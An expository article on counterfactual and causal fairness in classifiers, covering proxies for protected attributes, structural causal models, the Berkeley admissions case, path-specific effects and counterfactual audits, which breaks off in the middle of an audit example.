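# Counterfactual and Causal Fairness in Classifiers, and Measuring Reliance on a Protected Attribute by Changing a Proxy

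## Why tests of fairness use causal models

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about a person to predict a label, such as whether they will repay a loan or have a disease. Many classifiers first compute a numerical risk score from the facts and then use a threshold to turn the score into a label, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*. Lenders, insurers, employers and hospitals apply such rules to people, and the law often forbids them to treat people worse because of certain characteristics. In the United States these include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. A characteristic of this kind, on which a decision should not depend, is called a protected attribute and is usually written A.

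In causal approaches to fairness, the question is what a classifier would have predicted for a person had their protected attribute, or a proxy for it, been different. A classifier's reliance on the attribute is how much its predictions change when the information it has about the attribute changes. Nobody can observe the other version of the person, so any answer depends on assumptions about what causes what, and those assumptions are the source of most of the difficulty in the subject.

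### Leaving the attribute out

The obvious remedy is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if its decision process does not explicitly use the attribute. For example, a recruiter follows this rule by removing gender and ethnicity from résumés before scoring them (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025).

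Removing the protected attribute from a classifier's inputs mostly does not work, because other inputs carry the same information. A proxy is a feature, or a representation inside a model, that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. In credit scoring, postal code, employment history and spending patterns often act as proxies for race, according to *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026). A first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features, such as a browsing history, can too.

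Many weak proxies can together predict a protected attribute accurately. If the average of a normally distributed feature differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between two equally large groups, the best guess of a person's group from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same strength, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right 98% of the time. *Classification* gives visits to the website Pinterest as a real example of a weak clue to gender, and says that when such clues accumulate, a classifier that would have used A instead uses a redundant encoding of A in the other features and computes essentially the same function. People may not notice this encoding. For example, models can predict gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

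*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes an American health-care risk tool, covering roughly 200 million people a year, that used patients' predicted health-care costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients face more barriers to getting care and generally spend less on it as a result, so the tool could underestimate how sick they were without using race as an input. Only 17.7% of the patients it picked out for extra help were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues, who audited the tool in 2019, calculated that the share would be 46.5% without the bias.

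In simulated lending, however, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that unawareness did better than explicit fairness interventions. The paper suggests that protected attributes may correlate less with legitimate features in its synthetic data than in real lending. Unawareness ought to work when proxies are weak, so the result has little bearing on a bank whose data include postal codes.

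### Comparing groups

Another approach leaves the inputs alone and compares what happens to each group. Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the predicted one. Demographic parity demands equal rates of positive predictions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds makes the comparison only among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

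so that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Both criteria have well-known weaknesses. A company can satisfy demographic parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, even if it chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Equalized odds treats the recorded label as a measure of merit, even when the label reflects past injustice. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls such criteria observational because they depend only on the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Different causal processes can produce the same joint distribution. Building on a pair of scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro, the paper proves that no observational criterion can in general determine whether an attribute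 influences a prediction in an objectionable way.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer that wants to predict accident risk, Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. The insurer can see how strongly a driver favours red cars, X, but not how aggressive the driver is, U. Members of one racial group are likelier to drive red cars than other people, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The graph is

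A → X ← U → Y

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, along with a probability distribution for the unobserved background variables. Some simple numbers will do here. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let U have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = A + U
Y = U

in units where an average driver's accident risk is 0. The equations run one way only. The right-hand side fixes the left, so a change in U changes X, while a change in X leaves U where it was.

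An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally causes it. It replaces the variable's equation in the model with a constant and removes every arrow into the variable from the graph. Setting X to 1.5 is written do(X = 1.5), and is like the insurer giving every driver the same red car. Accident risk does not change, since Y = U and the intervention does not affect U. *Seeing* a driver with X = 1.5 is different, because such a driver is probably more aggressive than average and so has a higher expected accident risk. Carey and Wu therefore warn that P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are different quantities.

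A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same individual if one variable had been different. The standard method for computing one, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. For example, the insurer may want to know what would have happened to a driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 if A had been 0.

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the evidence. Since X = A + U, this driver's U must be 0.5.
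2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the new value, here A = 0.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations forward with the inferred background values. X becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and Y stays at 0.5.

Skipping the abduction gives the wrong answer. If the insurer only changes the 1 to a 0 in the driver's file and leaves X at 1.5, the file describes a different, much more aggressive driver with U = 1.5.

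Abduction can leave more than one possible value for U. Had the insurer known X but not A, the driver's U could have been 0.5 or 1.5, with probabilities of about 73% and 27% if U follows a normal distribution. The remaining steps then use both values, weighted by these probabilities, so the counterfactual is a distribution rather than a single value.

### How omitting race makes the insurer's prediction depend on race

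Now let the insurer fit a linear regression, the line that minimises the squared error in predicting Y. Under unawareness it may use only X. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, the variance of U. The variance of X is 0.25 from A plus 1 from U, or 1.25. So the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and because X averages 0.5 and Y averages 0, the prediction is

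Ŷ = 0.8(X − 0.5)

For the driver with X = 1.5 this gives 0.8. In the world where A is 0, the same driver has X = 0.5 and the prediction is 0. The driver's real accident risk is 0.5 in both worlds.

If the insurer regresses Y on both X and A, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so the prediction is X − A, which equals U.

| Predictor | Actual world (A = 1, X = 1.5) | Counterfactual world (A = 0, X = 0.5) |
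|---|---|---|
| X only: 0.8(X − 0.5) | 0.8 | 0 |
| X and A: X − A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Omitting A made the prediction depend on race. Race does not appear in the equation for accidents, and the regression that includes A uses it only to subtract race's contribution to the choice of car. Without A, that contribution stays in X, and the insurer prices it as if it were aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues prove this result for any nonzero coefficients in this linear model, and add that in this graph every non-constant predictor based on X alone has the same fault.

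In this example, the problem also shows up in group statistics. Suppose U is normal and the insurer flags every driver whose predicted risk is above average. If it predicts risk from X alone, it flags 69% of drivers with A = 1 and 31% of those with A = 0, although the two groups have identical accident risks. Among drivers whose true risk is above average, it flags everyone with A = 1 and 62% of those with A = 0. Among drivers whose true risk is below average, it wrongly flags 38% of those with A = 1 and nobody with A = 0. If it uses both X and A, it flags half of each group and makes no mistakes.

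Including the protected attribute as an input does not always make predictions fair. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts success after graduation, where gender affects success itself because of discrimination. This adds an arrow from A to Y. In the driver example, suppose that Y = U + 0.5A. Regression on both inputs again recovers Y perfectly, this time as X − 0.5A, and the driver's prediction falls from 1 to 0.5 when A changes from 1 to 0. Because the predictions match the outcome exactly, they reproduce its unfairness.

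The causal graph also determines which of the two original predictors depends on the protected attribute, and group statistics cannot settle the question here. Suppose the protected attribute is religion and there are two equally large towns. Everyone in town 1 has religion 1, everyone in town 0 has religion 0, and the dealers in town 1 happen to stock more red cars. Writing T for the town, A = T and X = T + U, with Y = U as before. Every combination of A, X and Y occurs exactly as often as in the first model, so demographic parity, equalized odds and every other observational criterion give the same results. But changing one driver's religion no longer changes the driver's car. The prediction from X alone, which depended on religion in the first model, now stays at 0.8. The prediction X − A, which did not depend on religion before, now goes from 0.5 to 1.5.

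### Associations, average effects and individual counterfactuals

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The lowest level is associations, which are facts about frequencies, such as that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is interventions, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache (*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, 2026). The highest is counterfactuals, because a model that can be used to answer them can also be used to answer the other two kinds of question. In the first insurance model, car preference and accident risk are clearly associated, with a slope of 0.8, but intervening on car preference has an average effect of zero on accident risk.

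The gap between an average effect and an individual counterfactual is easier to miss. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, imagine ten people whose average benefit from a treatment is 0.1. Five of them could gain 1 while the other five lose 0.8, so the average alone is not enough reason to treat everyone. Kusner and colleagues raise the same objection to fairness criteria that only require the average prediction to stay the same under do(A = a). A classifier could meet such a criterion while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

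A perfect randomised experiment would not close this gap. In another of Wu and Wang's examples, 40% of patients survive without a treatment and 60% survive with it. The treatment might save 20% of patients and kill none, or it might save 50% and kill 30%. Both possibilities fit the two survival rates, and a trial can measure only those rates because no patient is ever both treated and untreated.

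Comparing two people with the same observed features doesn't help either. Take two drivers with X = 1.5 in the original insurance model, one from each group. The driver with A = 1 has U = 0.5, and the driver with A = 0 has U = 1.5. The predictor X − A gives them 0.5 and 1.5, while the predictor that uses X alone gives both of them 0.8. An auditor who matched drivers on X, their taste in cars, would therefore reject X − A and accept the predictor that uses X alone, even though changing a driver's race changes only the second predictor's output, and does so for every driver. Kusner and colleagues work through this apparent contradiction in general form. The comparison at a fixed X shows an effect of race, but the people being compared have different background variables.

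Claims about individual counterfactuals require stronger assumptions than the other kinds of claim. The three steps require a structural causal model of how the data arose and a way to recover each person's background variables from it, and Wu and Wang note that these requirements may limit where the procedure can be used. Counterfactual fairness needs these stronger assumptions because it requires that an individual's prediction have the same distribution in the actual world and in one where the protected attribute differs. Tests that change a proxy, such as the name on an application, can rely on a claim about averages instead.

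## Deciding which causal effects count as unfair

A protected attribute can affect a prediction by more than one route, and people may object to some routes and accept others. Anyone who tests a classifier therefore has to decide which effects count as unfair before measuring them. The usual example is graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, where the conclusion about fairness depends on this decision.

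### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's graduate programmes. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures in *Science* in 1975. Each department made its own admissions decisions, so they looked for the departments responsible. They found a significant bias against women in four of the 85 departments and against men in six.

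The six largest departments show how this can happen.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and trailed by only three or four percentage points in the other two. But half of the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

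Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, controlled for department choice by calculating admission rates as if men and women had both applied to departments in the same proportions as the whole applicant pool. The rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. If the departments had instead admitted women at the men's rates, and women had applied where they actually did, women's overall rate would have stayed at 30%. If the departments had admitted men at the women's rates, and men had applied where they actually did, men's overall rate would have risen from 45% to 52%, mainly because of department A. The advantage to women within departments is therefore about zero, four or seven percentage points, depending on whether the weights come from the department choices of women, all applicants or men.

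Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, draw the admissions case as a graph with arrows from gender to department, from department to admission, and from gender directly to admission. If only the direct effect of gender counts as unfair, women were not treated unfairly overall, because the six departments treated them at least as well as men. If the effect through department choice also counts as unfair, so does the entire 14-point gap in admission rates.

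Comparing men and women within a department isolates the direct effect of gender on admission only if nothing else influences both department choice and admission. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal argued over one possible influence, the applicant's state of residence. Suppose a department draws men from everywhere but women mostly from out of state. Then its male and female applicants differ in residence as well as gender, and if residence matters for admission, the comparison mixes the effect of residence with the effect of gender.

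### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A mediator, written W, is a variable, such as department choice, that the protected attribute A influences and that influences the prediction. Let W(a) be the value the mediator would take under do(A = a), and let Ŷ(a, w) be the prediction with A set to a and W set to w. Then Ŷ(a), short for Ŷ(a, W(a)), is the prediction when A is set to a and W takes the value that results.

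The total effect of the attribute is the difference it makes by all causal routes together:

P(Ŷ(1) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

To separate the routes, imagine changing A for the prediction while leaving the mediator as it was. At Berkeley, with A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, Ŷ(1, W(0)) is the decision on an applicant whom the department treats as a man but who applied where she would have applied as a woman. Among people with A = 0, the direct effect is

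P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0)

and the indirect effect, through the mediator, is

P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)

An auditor who flips gender on each application and leaves the department alone measures only the direct effect, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out.

Groups can also differ for reasons that the attribute did not cause. A common cause of the attribute and the prediction produces an association between them, and researchers call this part of the gap spurious:

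P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0)

Everyone in this comparison has A set to 1, so any remaining difference comes from how the two groups already differed. The three quantities add up exactly to the observed gap, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), whatever the form of the equations. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) give the same decomposition with two signs reversed and credit it to earlier work by Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim. For the six Berkeley departments, if there are no common causes, the direct effect among women is about zero, the indirect effect is 14 points and the spurious part is zero.

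The car insurer example from the previous section shows why the decomposition matters. In the race version, race influences the choice of car, whereas in the religion version, the town determines both religion and the supply of red cars. The following decomposition for the two predictors uses average predictions in place of probabilities.

| Predictor | Version | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
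|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8(X − 0.5) | Race | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8(X − 0.5) | Religion | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X − A | Race | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X − A | Religion | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor X − A has no gap between groups in either version, but only because a direct effect of −1 cancels another effect. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a classifier to have no observed gap is almost never enough to control the causal effects.

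In the race version, a driver's race makes no difference to the final prediction from X − A, because the direct and indirect effects cancel for every driver. An auditor who objects to any direct use of race would still reject X − A. American courts distinguish disparate treatment, in which a decision uses the protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with the other routes. The correction that removes the overall effect of race here could therefore look like disparate treatment.

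Error rates have the same ambiguity. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, consider COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They imagine three simple classifiers: the first uses only race, the second uses only prior convictions, which race influences, and the third uses only background demographics that are associated with race. In their stylised population the three features always agree, so each classifier has the largest possible gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. All three violate equalized odds to the same degree, although the gap is direct in the first, indirect in the second and spurious in the third. Zhang and Bareinboim split the error-rate gap into these parts by comparing people with the same true label.

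### Path-specific effects and resolving variables

Most graphs have several indirect routes. A path-specific effect is the change in the prediction when A changes along chosen arrows and keeps its old value along all the others. In a linear model it is the product of the coefficients on the path. Suppose an employer scores applicants using education E and an interview mark X, where

E = 2A + N_E
X = A + 0.5E + N_X
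R = E + X

R is the score, and N_E and N_X stand for everything else that affects education and the interview, respectively. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score by 2 through education alone, by 1 through education's effect on the interview, and by 1 through A's direct effect on the interview. The total effect is 4.

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) and Silvia Chiappa (2019) proposed fairness criteria based on such effects. The user marks certain paths as discriminatory and requires the effect along them to be zero. For example, an employer could accept the 2 points that come through education alone but reject the 1 point that arises because interviewers favour graduates.

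Kilbertus and colleagues find it tedious to judge every path, so they ask for judgements about variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the user accepts as non-discriminatory, as department choice might be at Berkeley. A variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not itself resolving and a chain of arrows leads to it from A without passing through a resolving variable. Every path is therefore suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, whereas under their companion notion, proxy discrimination, every path is acceptable except those through a chosen proxy. Forbidding unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity if there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds if the true label is the only one.

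If education is resolving in the hiring example, 3 of the 4 points are acceptable and the point that reaches the interview directly from A is not. Dropping the interview would remove that point, but it would also discard the interview's useful information and an acceptable point that came through education. It works better to include A in the score, because R = E + X − A cancels exactly the unresolved point and keeps the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues find that, in general, the unresolved influence cannot be removed while keeping the resolved one unless the score uses A. The new score would still count as discriminatory under their graphical definition because it has an arrow from A, so they use an intervention to check for cancellation. They fix education independently of A and require that changing A then leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

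Judging a causal path acceptable doesn't settle how large its effect may be. A lender might accept that education influences repayment, then use a classifier that greatly exaggerates that influence. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose that the protected attribute should affect the prediction along an acceptable path exactly as much as it affects the actual outcome along that path. If a path accounts for a 5-point difference in repayment, it should account for a 5-point difference in predicted repayment.

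Their proposal also connects two criteria that usually conflict. Predictive parity requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1)

When groups differ in their real outcomes, a classifier cannot satisfy both predictive parity and demographic parity, except in degenerate cases. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the two as ends of a range. Accepting no causal path as fair leads to demographic parity, accepting every path leads to predictive parity, and accepting some paths leads to a criterion in between. They tie the choice to the legal idea of business necessity, under which an employer may use some features that correlate with a protected attribute because the job requires them.

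If the real outcome reflects unfairness, predictions that match it will too. For example, if the health-care tool from the previous section matched the real difference in costs between Black and white patients, its predictions would reflect their unequal access to care.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Even after a tester has chosen the resolving variables, no amount of observational data can reveal in general whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination. Theorem 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues, the impossibility result mentioned in the previous section, shows that this holds even for the most accurate predictor possible. The proof builds two models with different graphs and the same joint distribution.

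In the model called "mediated" here, the attribute A affects the outcome Y only through a feature X₁. In the "direct" model, A affects Y directly. A and Y each take the value 1 or −1. N(m, 1) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

| Mediated model | Direct model |
|---|---|
| A = 1 or −1 with equal chance | A = 1 or −1 with equal chance |
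| X₁ comes from N(A + 1, 1) with probability σ(2A), otherwise from N(A − 1, 1) | Y = 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
| Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | X₂ comes from N(Y, 1) |
| X₂ = X₁ − A | X₁ = A + X₂ |
| Best predictor: X₁ | Best predictor: A + X₂ |

The direct and mediated models give X₁ the same distribution within each group. In the direct model, X₁ is A plus Y plus normal noise, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A) and −1 otherwise. So X₁ comes from N(A + 1, 1) with probability σ(2A) and otherwise from N(A − 1, 1), as in the mediated model.

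Given A and X₁, Y has the same distribution in both models. In the mediated model, the probability that Y = 1 is σ(2X₁), so the log-odds are 2X₁. In the direct model, the log-odds given A alone are 2A. Observing X₂ adds 2X₂, the log of the ratio of the N(1, 1) density to the N(−1, 1) density at X₂. The total is 2(A + X₂), which equals 2X₁. Since X₂ = X₁ − A in both models, all four variables have the same joint distribution in both.

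Suppose X₁ is a resolving variable, perhaps a relevant qualification. In the mediated model, A reaches the best predictor only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the direct model, the best predictor uses A directly, along with X₂, which A influences through Y. Neither path passes through X₁, so the discrimination is unresolved. Yet the two predictors give every person the same score, because A + X₂ always equals X₁. The discrimination in the direct model counts as unresolved only because the score is computed from A and X₂. If it were computed from X₁ instead, every path from A to the score would pass through a resolving variable.

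The example relies on an exact cancellation. In the direct model, an arrow runs from A to Y, but the numbers happen to cancel so that A gives no further information about Y once X₁ is known. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often assume that such coincidences don't occur. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, the data could distinguish these two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors, since a designer may cancel an influence on purpose, as the employer did with R = E + X − A. Faithfulness also narrows the candidates only to a class of graphs that imply the same independences, and graphs in that class can still differ in the direction of an arrow.

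### Protecting only people whose outcome the attribute leaves unchanged

Another approach classifies people instead of paths. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, argue that a college should ignore a leg disability when admitting students, while a coach choosing runners may reasonably consider it. The difference is whether the disability affects the outcome the decision is about. Their criterion, principal counterfactual fairness, therefore requires that changing the attribute not change the decision only for people whose own outcome would be the same with or without the attribute (Y(0) = Y(1)).

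Nobody can list the people this criterion protects, for the same reason that survival rates in Wu and Wang's example could not show how many patients a treatment saved. If 60% of applicants would succeed at a job with A = 0 and 40% with A = 1, the criterion might protect anywhere from none to 80% of them. Li and colleagues therefore derive statistical bounds and adjust a classifier's decisions afterwards, changing as few of them as possible.

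A similarly named criterion has the same problem. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) groups people by how the decision would affect them, instead of by how the protected attribute would. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that, in general, it is impossible to determine whether a decision-maker meets this criterion, even with unlimited data.

A more serious worry about principal counterfactual fairness is that discrimination can itself change a person's outcome. At the university in Kusner and colleagues' example, gender affects success after graduation because employers discriminate. A woman whose career would suffer for that reason has Y(0) ≠ Y(1), so the criterion does not protect her when she applies. The criterion suits the runner much better than her, although the equation for the outcome looks the same in both cases.

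### Who decides which paths are acceptable

Every criterion in this section requires someone to decide which influences are acceptable, and critics correctly object that this is a moral judgement that a causal graph cannot settle. Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and blamed earlier stages of education, where socialisation "shunted" women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. But the same figures would have arisen if departments with high admission rates had discouraged women from applying, or had a reputation for treating them badly. In that case, discrimination would have lowered women's overall admission rate through their choice of department.

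The US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) had the same causal structure. The company required a high-school diploma for better-paid jobs, and fewer Black applicants had one. Race influenced education, which determined who got the job, much as gender influenced department choice at Berkeley. The court ruled that business necessity did not justify the requirement, so the mediator, education, counted as evidence of discrimination.

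Moral theories can guide decisions about which effects are unfair, but they disagree. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a form of egalitarianism that permits inequalities resulting from people's responsible choices. On that view, department choice is a good candidate for a resolving variable if applicants chose freely, but not if they were steered. Someone who cares mainly about whether the admissions procedure was sound might accept the path through department choice in both cases.

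Defenders of causal methods reply that the graph at least makes the judgement explicit. Plečko and Bareinboim leave the choice of acceptable paths to social consensus and the law, and use the graph to work out what follows from that choice. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. People who accept the Berkeley graph can agree that the direct effect among women was about zero and the indirect effect 14 points, and argue only about why women chose the departments they did. Old recruitment material or interviews with applicants could help answer that question, and a revised graph could separate applicants' interests from the discouragement they faced.

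The reply is weaker when the injustice is missing from the graph. For example, a university might cut the funding of any department popular with women, so that those departments can admit fewer people. The Berkeley graph covers individual applicants, their departments and their results, but has no variable for university policy. The policy would appear only as low admission rates in certain departments, so anyone who had accepted department choice as a resolving variable would also have accepted the policy's effects.

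## Testing and training for counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness treats every causal path from the protected attribute to the prediction as unfair, so nobody has to decide which paths are acceptable. The harder part is specifying a structural causal model, which is needed both to audit a classifier, by working out what each person's features would have been if their protected attribute had been different, and to train a predictor that meets the criterion.

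### The definition and a way to satisfy it

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Both sides condition on the same x and a, so they describe the same person. The left side is the prediction in the actual world. The right side is the prediction after abduction, action and prediction with A set to a′.

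The definition compares distributions of predictions, not single predictions. A lender who tosses a coin for every borderline applicant satisfies it, because the chance of a loan is one half in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, even if the coin lands differently. Kusner and colleagues also consider a stricter version, which this lender would fail, in which the two predictions must be equal with certainty. Neither version requires accuracy, so even a predictor that gives everyone the same score is counterfactually fair.

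Their Lemma 1 gives a simple way to satisfy the definition. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A, meaning variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. To prove it, let W be any such variable and follow the three steps:

1. Abduction uses the same evidence, x and a, for both worlds, so it gives the background variables the same distribution in both.
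2. Action changes only A.
3. Prediction recomputes only the variables downstream of A, and W is not one of them.

So W has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any function of W.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The insurer's predictor X − A uses both A and a descendant of A, and it is fair because the two influences cancel. The lemma also lets a predictor use causes of the protected attribute, which can look like a loophole. For example, a predictor could use a mother's race, because it influences her child's race and is not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mistake would be in the choice of protected attributes, since a protected attribute's causes should normally be protected too.

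Comparing people with the same features can still show an average effect of A on a fair predictor, as it did for the two drivers with the same taste in cars. If X = A + U and Ŷ = λU, holding X at x while changing A from a′ to a forces U to change from x − a′ to x − a, so the average prediction changes by

λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a)

For any one person, U stays the same in both worlds, and so does Ŷ.

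### Three levels of assumptions

Lemma 1 leaves open where the non-descendants come from. Kusner and colleagues describe three options, in order of how much they assume.

- **Level 1** uses only observed features that are not descendants of A. It requires a rough causal ordering and nothing more, but few recorded features are unaffected by race or sex.
- **Level 2** postulates an unobserved variable, such as a student's knowledge, that influences the observed features with some randomness. The features then give a probability distribution for it.
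- **Level 3** makes the model fully deterministic. For example, each feature may equal a function of its causes plus an error term. Subtraction recovers the error term, which becomes an input to the predictor.

Their training procedure, FairLearning, takes the causal model as given and works as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several samples of the background variables U from their distribution given that person's x and a.
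2. Replace the person's record with one copy for each sample, and attach the sample to the copy.
3. Train a predictor of Y on these copies, using only U and the observed non-descendants of A as inputs.
4. For a new person, draw samples of U in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

The protected attribute and its descendants help to infer U, but the predictor itself never receives them.

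At Level 2, much depends on what the unobserved variable measures. Kusner and colleagues fitted a Level 2 model to 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. The model treated arrests, searches, frisks and the use of force as effects of race and one latent factor, which they labelled "Criminality" and assumed to be independent of race. They say the model has no solid theoretical basis and is only an illustration. Most of those records describe what officers did, so the factor could just as well measure how suspicious a man looked to them. A predictor built on it would count as counterfactually fair in either case.

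### The law school experiment

The main experiment in the same paper uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict each student's first-year average grade from race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grade-point average (GPA). Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence all of these scores through social factors, so no observed features were left for Level 1.

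For Level 2, they assumed that race, sex and a latent variable K, the student's knowledge, all influence the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade. K has a standard normal distribution, the GPA and first-year grade are normally distributed with means that are linear in K, race and sex, and the LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution. They inferred K for each student and predicted the first-year grade from K alone.

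For Level 3 they assumed that

GPA = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + ε_G

with a similar equation for the LSAT score. They regressed each score on race and sex, kept the residuals as estimates of the error terms, and predicted the first-year grade from those. In effect, this compares each student with the average for students of the same race and sex. The whole gap between the group averages counts as an effect of race or sex, and nothing in the regression tests whether it is one.

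| Predictor | Inputs | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (latent knowledge) | Inferred K | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (additive errors) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size for the prediction errors, is about 5% higher for Fair Add than for the full model and about 6% higher for Fair K. The stronger assumptions of Level 3 made Fair Add slightly more accurate than Fair K.

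To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the latent-knowledge model was true. They fitted it, generated data with the students' actual race and sex and again with different ones, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted too, but less. Neither model's predictions shifted much when sex changed, because the fitted latent-knowledge model had only a weak link from sex to the scores.

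This check shows how unfair the ordinary predictors would be if the fitted model were true. It cannot show that the model is true, and Fair K would pass it by construction. Kusner and colleagues defend the design as standard for causal methods, where researchers accept the assumptions and study how an algorithm behaves with limited data. That defence is reasonable for the algorithm, but a law school checking whether its own predictions were fair would still need evidence that the model is true.

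The additive-error model has one consequence that can be tested with data. If the error terms are independent of race and sex, any predictor built on them satisfies demographic parity. The residuals average about zero in every group by construction, so if this fails, the spread or shape of the distributions would have to differ between groups.

### Auditing an existing classifier

An auditor who wants to test someone else's classifier needs the causal model only to generate counterfactual inputs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, I, and the auditor wants to know whether nationality, N, affects the predictions. N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and the assumed equation is

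I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. If he had been an immigrant, his income would have been 0.7. The auditor runs the classifier on both incomes, repeats this for everyone in the test data, and counts how often the predicted label changes.

*The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) arranges these counts in a table of original against counterfactual predictions. Suppose an auditor tests a loan classifier on 200 women and generates a male version of each applicant.

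| | Refused as a man | Approved as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Refused as a woman | 102 | 18 |
| Approved as a woman | 2 | 78 |

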